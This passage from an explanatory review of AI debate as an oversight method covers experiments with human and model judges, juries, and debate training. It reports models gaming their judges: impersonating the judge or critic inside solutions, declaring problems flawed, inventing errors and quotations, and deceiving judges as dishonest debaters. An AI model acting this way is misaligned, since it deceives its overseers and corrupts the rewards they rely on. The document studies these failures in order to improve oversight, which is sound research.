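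Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into such flights and gave up. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The dishonest one argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judges were told not to look anything up and had no verified quotations like those in the QuALITY experiments, so they mostly had to decide which account was more plausible.

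Three groups judged a debate this way. Two of them then discussed it, but the table shows their answers before the discussion.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, assigned adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |
| Debate, no discussion | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, later discussed with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 | 21 |
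| Debate, later discussed with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 | 18 |

The main result is a statistically significant increase in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. But this group started below 50%, so even random changes of mind would have raised its score. With only 92 people, 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it can't be clearly distinguished from guessing. Combining all three debate groups gives a better estimate. Among these 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly better than chance.

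The average combines judges with very different accuracy. In the group of 92, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the right general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the wrong one. The second group gained more but was still wrong more often than right. The same was true in every arrangement the researchers tried.

Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first claim before the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, since judges asked about the debated claim scored about the same, at 57.6%. The evidence for this is weak, because the 58.4% was not significantly above chance and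 the data are compatible with a difference between the two groups of more than ten points in either direction.

### What one verdict is worth

Suppose a judge is right 57.6% of the time, whether the answer being judged is right or wrong. Someone who thought a proposal had a 50% chance of being right should raise that to 57.6% after a favorable verdict. If the proposal came from a model that is right 90% of the time, an unfavorable verdict should lower the estimate only to 87%. Changes this small would rarely justify a different decision.

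Such verdicts may still be useful for training, which uses thousands of them, but they are little help to someone deciding whether to adopt a single research plan.

Keeping only the confident verdicts improves accuracy somewhat. Among judges who worked alone or had not yet talked to other people, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Of the verdicts given with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, 75.0% were right, but these made up only 27.6% of the total. Confidence can also be misleading. In consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73, although accuracy fell slightly.

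These scores are far below the 84% and 88% that people reached in the best QuALITY debates. A likely reason is that the verified quotations in QuALITY gave judges facts that neither side could deny, whereas here a debater could deny that a technology existed.

### The same debates before model judges

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to eight language models. The table gives the models' accuracy when the researchers did not try to influence their beliefs.

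| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The study's title is therefore fair about who improved, but the five commercial models all finished far ahead of the human judges. This is because the models already had most of the facts, so the debate gave them little new information.

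The small models were poor judges for a different reason, which was a bias toward whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama showed a similar bias.

The researchers instructed models to hold false general beliefs so that they would start out wrong as judges. Debate then made Claude Sonnet 4 a slightly worse judge (from 13.1% to 8.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro a better one (from 3.5% to 20.2%). As the researchers acknowledge, a model that sticks to its false belief may only be following instructions, so this is weak evidence about how models change their minds.

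### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied topics on which people hold strong opinions. The judges were 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. They assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o argued in three rounds, with access to reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies with an assigned adviser.

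| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Accept the consensus | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate's final advantage was about 15 points among people who accepted the consensus and about 5 among skeptics, though the advantage among skeptics could easily be due to chance. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* added human judgments of climate change claims and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

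Both groups began with nearly the same accuracy, so their general attitude to COVID-19 did little to help them judge the individual claims. Someone who believes in masks may still not know whether homemade cloth ones block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The study is good evidence that debate can help people who have strong opinions on a subject, but weaker evidence that it can correct those opinions, which the experiment by Carro and colleagues tested more directly.

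Judges were also too sure of themselves. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than if they had always answered 50%. After consultancies, in which they heard from one adviser, they scored 0.335, considerably worse than if they had always answered 50%.

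### When the judge knows what the model thinks

In both experiments, nobody told the judge which answer the AI model would have chosen. Recchia and colleagues instead showed judges a model's answers and told them that it was usually, but not always, right. This invites *automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine is correct and overlook evidence against it.

Their first study gave 192 participants difficult two-option questions, 75% of which GPT-4 answered correctly. Everyone could talk to the model before giving a final answer. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, much as in double consultancy.

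Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. Such an advantage is hard to achieve because the model is usually right. When a model is right three times out of four, a loss of one percentage point in people's accuracy on its right answers cancels a gain of three points on its wrong ones. The gain needed to offset that loss grows as models improve, reaching 19 points when the model is right 95% of the time.

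In the second study, participants read long answers from the same model and checked them online. One group also received the model's advice on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Neither study included a real debate, because nobody rebutted the arguments. Their results still raise a problem for debates between a proposer and a critic, where the judge knows from the start which answer the stronger model chose. The critic may have to overcome the judge's trust in the proposer as well as the proposer's arguments.

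### Does persuasive skill cancel out?

In experiments in 2026, AI models were more persuasive than expert humans, including champion debaters. This could mean that they will be able to mislead any human judge. Another interpretation is that debate offsets this advantage by giving both sides equal skill, so the judge decides based on the evidence.

The risk that judges will be misled is clearest when they have a single adviser. In 140 of the consultancies run by Rahman and colleagues, the judge was right at first and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. About half of these judges changed their minds. Advisers who argued for the right answer won over more than 75% of the judges who had started out wrong. Advisers were therefore more persuasive when they were right, but not by nearly enough to protect a judge who hears only one side.

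An opponent does much to protect judges from being talked out of a right answer. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 44% of judges who started out right ended up wrong after consultancy, where one side argues unopposed, compared with 16% across the three debate groups. Rahman and colleagues split their judges by initial confidence and found the same pattern, with judges abandoning 27 to 41% of right answers in consultancy and 12 to 20% in debate.

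But adding an opponent did not clearly help judges who started with the wrong answer. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 41% of these judges switched to the right answer after consultancy and 35% after debate. Rahman and colleagues also found no reliable difference. In these two studies, debate's advantage over an assigned adviser therefore seems to come mainly from keeping judges who were right from changing their minds.

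Some direct evidence suggests that the two debaters' persuasive skills offset each other. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive, although part of that skill was finding good quotations. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o play judges with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's background and could tailor their arguments to it, and 77.3% when the debaters didn't know it. Tailoring by both sides apparently did no harm, but the judges were not people and nobody had trained the debaters to exploit them.

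Equal skill is also not enough if the judge already leans towards the wrong answer, because the dishonest debater can appeal to what the judge believes while the honest one has to overturn it. This is the most likely explanation for the 44.4% accuracy of people who began with a false general belief. When debaters are equally skilled, errors that many judges share are a greater danger than eloquence.

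### Why a majority vote may not help

Judges' errors are *random* if they vary unpredictably between people or occasions, for instance because somebody misread a sentence. They are *systematic* if people tend to make the same mistake about the same question. Asking more people reduces the effect of random errors but does little about systematic ones.

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

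0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

Now suppose that one question in five touches on a common misconception. Each judge is right 20% of the time on those questions and 95% of the time on the others, so the average is still 80%. The majority is right on 99.3% of the ordinary questions but only 10.4% of the misleading ones:

0.8 × 99.3% + 0.2 × 10.4% = 81.5%.

The jury's majority vote now improves accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. A jury of a thousand would do no better than a single judge, because it would get nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every misleading one wrong. If a dishonest debater could steer every debate towards a misconception, a single judge would be right 20% of the time and the jury of three only 10.4%.

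An average error rate can be a poor guide to safety. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimization concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The same problem occurs in debate as judge hacking, in which debaters learn during training to exploit such mistakes.

### Juries in practice

Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) called for research on judge hacking and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce it. A debater can't exploit all the jurors' misconceptions with one argument if those misconceptions differ, but adding jurors who share a misconception doesn't help.

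To test voting, Carro and colleagues formed 72 juries of three after the experiment, each made up of people who had judged the same debate separately. The majority's answer was right in 43.1% of juries before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%, a difference of only two juries.

The improvement was very uneven. Voting makes the side that is already likely to win even more likely to win. After the debate, juries were right 83.3% of the time when most members had the right general belief and 41.7% of the time when most had the wrong one.

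Weak judges need a large jury to be reliable, even if their errors are independent. If each judge is right 57.6% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 61.3% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 115 judges. That many judges would be expensive for a single decision and far too expensive for each step of training.

Discussion was less effective than voting. When groups of people discussed a debate for three to ten minutes, their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people discussed a debate with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

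A jury of models can become less accurate when its members are too similar. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% accuracy when they had to reach a consensus. Members in the minority often gave in to the majority whether or not it was right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and simulated backgrounds. The researchers changed both features at once, so it's unclear which one mattered, and they didn't test voting with mixed panels. Different models may also share errors if they learned from similar data.

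### Planning for errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes changing the rules of debate so that an argument has to hold up despite some of the judges' mistakes, rather than trying to make judges more accurate.

The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a rule *R* that picks out questions on which he rejects human judgment. Whenever the debate reaches such a question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. The only limit is

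Pr(*R* rejects *x*) ≤ ε,

where *x* is a question drawn at random from an agreed distribution. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

Suppose Alice's case rests on 200 human judgments, the distribution consists of those 200 questions, and ε is 1%. Bob can overturn two judgments. If Alice's conclusion needs all 200, she loses, but if it would still hold with ten reversed, she wins. As in prover-estimator debate, the rule favors conclusions with several independent lines of support and rejects true ones that depend on every step.

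Bob's rule might be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question separately, resetting it every time, as in cross-examination. Random samples would show whether the copy rejects too many questions. But the copy would need to have thought through much of the dispute in advance.

Choosing the distribution of questions is a harder problem. People may be reliable on the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could lead them to strange questions on which they are usually wrong. Developers could instead use the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, which they can observe, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

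In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai gives an example of the opposite danger. Questions about any one computer program are a tiny fraction of questions about all programs, so Bob could reject every answer relevant to the program in dispute. Similarly, if the distribution covered everything people might be asked, Bob could reject every answer relevant to a research plan, and Alice would lose however good the plan was.

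Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could check some answers, and that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second method sets the limit by what is competitive rather than what is safe.

*Can we trust the judge?* proposes modeling people's biases with signal detection theory, which measures how well someone distinguishes true claims from false ones separately from how readily they say "true". Such a model could correct for a known tendency to say "true", but fitting it requires questions with known answers, and a debater might find a bias that those questions did not reveal.

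Voudouris and colleagues say it is crucial that a judge be reliable on the worst claims a debater can steer the argument towards, not just on average. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether people meet this standard, because the researchers chose the statements that the debaters had to defend.

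## Training debaters on the judge's verdicts

Most of the debaters in the previous sections were people or models following instructions. Their debates can show whether opponents find flaws and whether judges recognize them, but testing premise 3, that training on verdicts leads the debaters towards best play, requires experiments in which the verdicts change the debaters. Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as this kind of training. In 2018, OpenAI compared this training to the *self-play* of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself.

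A model that is only instructed to debate writes the arguments it already tends to produce, whereas training has a model try many arguments and reinforces the ones that win. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that fools the judge. A researcher who reads 100 debates will probably never see it, but a training run that scores a million answers will reward it about 100 times. Training may also turn up honest arguments that the untrained model would rarely have written. Tests with instructed models can therefore make debate look either better or worse than it is.

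Training also changes what counts as success, because the developer keeps only the proposer's answers afterwards. Kenton and colleagues, who ran the largest experiment so far, compare the critic to a defense lawyer who argues as hard as possible even if the client is guilty. The critic can even lie, as long as the proposer's answers improve. The judge can also misjudge many individual answers, provided that correct answers get more reward on average than wrong ones.

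### The first attempts

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained debaters based on Anthropic's Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. Earlier models had struggled to engage with each other's arguments, so each debater wrote a single statement without seeing its opponent's. Its reward was the margin by which the judge preferred its answer, which was negative if it lost.

The debaters became more convincing. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions also rose, from 73.1% to 77.7%. But those figures compare successive versions of the judge, which Radhakrishnan was training on the correct answers at the same time. Stronger debaters had no clear effect on the accuracy of any one version.

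A year later, Arnesen and colleagues did find such an effect. They trained a judge, based on GPT-4-Turbo, to imitate human verdicts from earlier QuALITY debates, then left it unchanged. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. At each turn, a debater wrote two speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate after each. They trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

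The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became about four percentage points more accurate. The researchers also trained advisers for consultancy. The judge believed the trained advisers more often (50% of the time, up from 36%) but was no more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. Trained advisers appeared to quote less, though the change was barely significant, and nearly all the quotes in their second speech repeated quotes from the first. The debaters who did best with the trained judge also tended to do best with GPT-4o, which played no part in training (a correlation of 0.98). For advisers the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

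This result was encouraging, but the gain was small and debate already worked well on the task. The researchers also assigned each debater its answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether training teaches a model to choose the true answer.

### Training against a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which the model chose its own answers and the judge could see the whole problem. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high school students. Each debate had four steps:

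1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads it and writes a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward *r* is the share of the eight verdicts in her favor, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six verdicts favor Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

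A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice and Bob and learned from both roles. Alice and Bob could reason at length in private before writing. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. Working alone, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

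The researchers compared debate with a baseline without Bob, in which the judge saw only Alice's solution. They also trained a model on the true answers to estimate how well any judge could do. In the other runs, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

To find out whether the judge could still tell right from wrong, they used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The formula is

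MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)),

where *TP* is the number of right answers approved, *TN* wrong answers rejected, *FP* wrong answers approved and *FN* right answers rejected.

Suppose Alice submits 100 solutions, of which 70 are right. The table shows an invented judge before and after she learns to exploit it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
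| Right answers approved (*TP*) | 63 | 68 |
| Right answers rejected (*FN*) | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong answers approved (*FP*) | 12 | 27 |
| Wrong answers rejected (*TN*) | 18 | 3 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 81% | 71% |
| MCC | 0.53 | 0.15 |

In the first column, the MCC is (63 × 18 − 12 × 7) / √(75 × 70 × 30 × 25) = 1,050 / 1,984 = 0.53. Alice's reward rises although she solves no more problems. The judge's share of correct verdicts still looks passable, but the MCC reveals the change. The MCC is positive exactly when the judge approves right answers more often than wrong ones (*t* > *f*, in the terms of the first section), so it shows whether Alice still has a reason to be right.

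### What debate changed

In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the MCC steadily fell, but with debate the MCC stayed level for much longer. The next table gives the model's highest accuracy under each kind of training on problems it had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% | Stayed level |
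| True answers | 77.3% | Stayed level |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues rightly consider the lack of a decline more important than the two extra points. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that has to be stopped at the peak is of little use.

The baseline declined because Alice began adding comments to her solutions written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. She also declared some problems flawed and skipped difficult steps. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she did not impersonate him or the judge.

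In a further experiment, the model started exploiting the judge sooner when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. They suggest that such tricks spread easily because a weakness in the judge may be the same on every problem, whereas a mathematical skill often helps with only a few. Two simpler remedies made matters worse. Alice exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side, and her performance peaked lower when she had to write in short numbered steps.

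The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak accuracy was really higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also rests on only three baseline runs and four debate runs.

Slower learning is another possible explanation. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's. They also used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems. Slower learning would delay reward hacking even if Bob contributed nothing, and the researchers don't report a baseline slowed to match. The long plateau under debate is some evidence against this explanation, since the baseline began to decline soon after its peak.

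The experiment is also relevant to the worry that two debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies and then start lying again. The researchers had Alice play against slightly older and newer versions of Bob, and vice versa. Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and Alice about 40% of the way through. Neither showed clear signs of cycling.

### Weaker judges and debaters told to mislead

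The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Alice quickly exploited this judge when she argued alone. Bob's critique helped, and adding a round in which Alice answered Bob helped more. With that extra round, training on the weakened judge's verdicts produced a model almost as accurate as training on the normal judge's verdicts with Bob's critique alone. The extra round didn't help the normal judge, probably because one critique was already enough to keep it reliable.

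In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, sometimes clumsily, as when one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". About a fifth of the way through training, she had learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. She ended up about as accurate as an Alice without the instruction. The same happened in the baseline, but debate again reached a higher peak and kept the judge more reliable.

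Bob, by contrast, invented errors in Alice's arithmetic when he was instructed to mislead the weakened judge, and training did not correct this habit because the judge accepted them. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as before. Kenton and colleagues rightly call this a mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is much easier to unlearn than a goal that a model acquired in earlier training.

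### How critics exploit the judge

Debate worked in this experiment only because the researchers restricted Bob. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They think that with current models and rules, debate training leads to judge hacking unless the players are restricted.

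Even with the limit, Bob's behavior was far from ideal. He often identified steps that Alice had really skipped, but he also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The researchers had told him to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding earned him little reward. With the weakened judge, he routinely made up quotations from Alice's solution and wrote in bold and capital letters, and Alice's replies became just as aggressive.

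Although the 150-word limit stops Bob from overwhelming the judge, it may be too short for Bob to explain a subtle mistake. This matters little when a critic can point to one wrong multiplication, but it would matter more in a dispute over a ten-year research plan.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether Bob could learn to convince the judge of the truth. They held Alice fixed and used the true answers to reward Bob in one of two ways. When his reward depended on classifying her solutions correctly, he learned to do so reasonably well. When it depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob evidently had information that he couldn't convey to the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its verdict.

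*Critique-RL* (2025) describes a related problem in a setup with no judge. When critics were rewarded for helping another model revise its answer, they got better at recognizing either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at recognizing the other kind. Rewarding accurate classification first and helpfulness later worked better, but this requires known answers, and debate is supposed to work without them.

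Models find some of a judge's weaknesses much sooner than others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable graders, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. The models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never found the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to find. A separate AI auditor that had no access to the judge flagged all six affected runs. These were not debates, but the result suggests that a short trial could easily miss a weakness that a longer run would exploit, and that developers should audit what the model writes as well as its reward.

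Debate training also takes more steps to reach peak accuracy and makes the software more complicated. Alice and Bob may interfere with each other's learning when one model plays both, but using two models would double the memory required.

### Two experiments with different results

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but so did judge hacking. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first called a solution correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

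The proposer kept improving because training compares its solutions with one another, so right ones only have to lose less often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic cuts the approval rate for right answers (*t*) from 90% to 20% and the rate for wrong answers (*f*) from 30% to 5%. A right answer still wins four times as often as a wrong one. But the gap between the two rates, which is the proposer's incentive to be right, shrinks from 60 percentage points to 15, and it disappears if the critic can get everything rejected. Hacking the judge means raising *f* for a proposer and lowering *t* for a critic.

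Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approached the question without changing the models. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model then scored the results. Choosing the solutions that scored best imitates some of the effect of training. If the proposer picks the best of *n* random draws from *N* solutions, the chance that it picks the one ranked *i*-th from the bottom is

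(*i*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, drawing ten instead of one raises the top-ranked solution's chance of being selected from 2% to about 18%. The same method can select the critiques that do the most damage to the proposer.

On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the critic's most effective attacks made no clear difference in programming, grid puzzles or formal proofs. A reply from the proposer improved results for programs and puzzles but worsened them for proofs. The main test covered only 28 problems, and the estimates became noisier as the researchers selected more strongly, so they could have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

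One of their examples shows that a critique can win even when part of it is false. A program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. The critic tested it on three points in a row, starting in the middle. The program answered 6, the critic said the correct answer was 4, and the judge then gave the program no chance of being right. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end and then an average of four to reach the other. The critic had found an input on which the program fails but had miscalculated the correct answer, and the judge evidently didn't notice.

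The table compares the three experiments.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Training | Training | Selecting among samples |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B |
| Task | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programs, puzzles, formal proofs |
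| Length of critiques | At most 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Effect of debate on the proposer | Higher peak, no decline | More accurate than without a critic | More accurate in most settings |
| Effect on the judge or critic | Judge stayed reliable | Judge rejected many right answers | Optimizing the critic added little |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with Wells and colleagues partly to the starting model. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions, so the researchers had to limit how long it could reason. The critic then had little left to learn except persuasion. The critic's longer speeches probably mattered too, since Bob also took over when he had no word limit. No experiment has varied these features one at a time.

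The disagreement about whether the critic needs training is more important. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer did no better than the baseline when the critic did not learn. Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that an untrained critic is enough. A likely reason for the difference is that a proposer in real training can learn over thousands of problems what a fixed critic overlooks, whereas selection carries nothing over from one problem to the next. If so, selection is a low-compute way to compare debate rules but a poor test of whether a judge will remain reliable when debaters are trained on its verdicts.

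### When training misses the honest strategy

These experiments show how particular models behaved, but not what debate training can guarantee. Lechner and colleagues, whose theoretical results came up earlier, study debaters that must infer from the verdicts which of several possible judges they face. The debaters aren't told the right answers, so a debater that wins doesn't know whether its answer was right.

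A simple example shows how a debater can fail to learn an honest winning strategy even though one exists. The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and Alice can support her answer with one of two arguments. One is sound, and if she uses it, the judge gives the correct verdict whatever Bob says. If she uses the other, the judge adopts Bob's answer. Alice can therefore always win by giving the right answer with the sound argument, but she doesn't know which combination that is, so she tries combinations at random and keeps the first one that wins.

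If Bob always agrees with her, she may start with the wrong answer and the unsound argument and win with them forever. This has a one in four chance of happening, so she makes at least 250 mistakes on average over 1,000 rounds. If Bob always contradicts her, she loses with every combination except the honest one, but Bob has no reason to prefer contradicting her if he considers only the worst case. This failure seems avoidable in practice, since reinforcement learning would reward Bob for every debate he won by disagreeing. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Bob did learn to stop conceding.

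A second example compares rivals with debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge accepts. Most of its questions are new each time, and the right answer to these is always "no". Alice has to support that answer by guessing which of two arguments the judge will accept. Bob can refute her if she guesses wrong, so she loses half of these debates whatever she does. One other question may come up repeatedly, and the judge announces its right answer regardless of what the debaters say. Cooperating debaters remember that answer and make at most one mistake.

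A rival Alice might instead guess at random every time this question appears. She would lose half the time, which is no worse than the losses she can't avoid on the other questions, so her strategy is as good as any when judged by its worst case. But if the question came up 1,000 times, she would get about 500 answers wrong.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that cooperative debaters can learn on some problems where adversarial ones can't. Their example shows only that rewarding debaters for beating each other doesn't guarantee that they learn the truth. Such rewards don't prevent them from learning it, because an adversarial Alice who remembered the judge's answer would do just as well in the worst case and make at most one mistake. Cooperation also risks making verdicts uninformative, because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, verdicts are informative only if both sides try as hard as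 they can to win.

The most worrying result from Lechner and colleagues is that a judge's mistakes can multiply. If *k* of the judge's verdicts are wrong, ideal cooperating debaters may give roughly *k* × *d* wrong answers, where *d* is the most they would give under a perfect judge.

Suppose one question keeps coming up and there are 40 possible arguments. If the right answer is "no", the judge always says "no". If it is "yes", the judge says "yes" only when a debater uses one decisive argument, and the debaters don't know which argument that is. They can try two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between "yes" and "no" during those rounds, they give ten wrong answers and none after that, so *d* is 10.

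Now suppose the judge wrongly says "no" the first 20 times it hears the decisive argument. The debaters then have to try every argument 21 times, which takes 420 rounds and produces 210 wrong answers. According to the theorem, no strategy can do much better in the worst case, where the average is almost 200 wrong answers over 800 rounds. A judge who errs in at most 2.5% of rounds can therefore leave the model wrong in almost 25% of them. Lechner and colleagues also prove that a suitable strategy averages at most 16 × *k* × *d* wrong answers.

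Occasional random errors would do much less harm in this example, because the debaters could repeat a promising argument and see whether it worked again. Here, all 20 errors fall on the one argument that would have settled the question. Real judges may come close to this pattern if they share a misconception, which a jury would not correct, or if they refuse to change their minds. Kenton and colleagues suspected that their own judge resisted changing its answer, because Bob struggled to convince it even though he could tell right solutions from wrong ones.

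## From a verdict to accepting a proposal

Suppose the first three premises hold, so that opponents find flaws, judges recognize them and training produces debaters who play well. Premise 4 is that a correct verdict is then enough to justify acting on a proposal. Whether a verdict is enough depends on what it is about and what happens if it is wrong.

Michael gives long reports on public policy or scientific experiments as examples of work that people struggle to reward correctly, because they may not understand the science or the consequences. A plan for a national power grid raises both problems. Suppose an AI system proposes to rebuild a country's grid over 15 years, replacing gas-fired power stations with wind farms and batteries. A second system attacks the plan, and the energy minister, who is not an engineer, has to judge.

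### What the minister would have to decide

The plan contains several kinds of claim, and the experiments cover only some of them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example from the plan | What could settle it | Closest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | A third of the large transformers are over 40 years old | The operators' records | Debates about stories the judge hasn't read |
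| Calculation | The lights stay on if any single line fails | A computer simulation | Debates about programs and puzzles |
| Forecast | Peak demand will grow by 30% in 15 years | Nothing yet | None |
| Completeness | The plan overlooks no serious risk | One overlooked risk refutes it, but nothing proves it | Criticism of programs, in part |
| Value | Cheaper electricity is worth more power cuts in remote areas | No evidence can settle it alone | None |

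Debate looks most promising for facts and calculations. If the plan quotes the transformer records selectively, the critic can quote the missing entry, much as debaters did with the QuALITY stories. If losing one particular line would bring down the grid, the critic can name the line and the minister can have engineers simulate the failure.

Forecasts are harder to judge. If a critic points out that the demand forecast assumes millions of new electric cars, while the cost estimate assumes that nobody charges one in the evening, the minister can see the conflict. But if both sides have consistent forecasts, one of 20% growth and the other of 40%, there may be nothing for the minister to check. The outcome won't fully settle who reasoned better either, since an event that a sound forecast gives a 10% chance still happens one time in ten.

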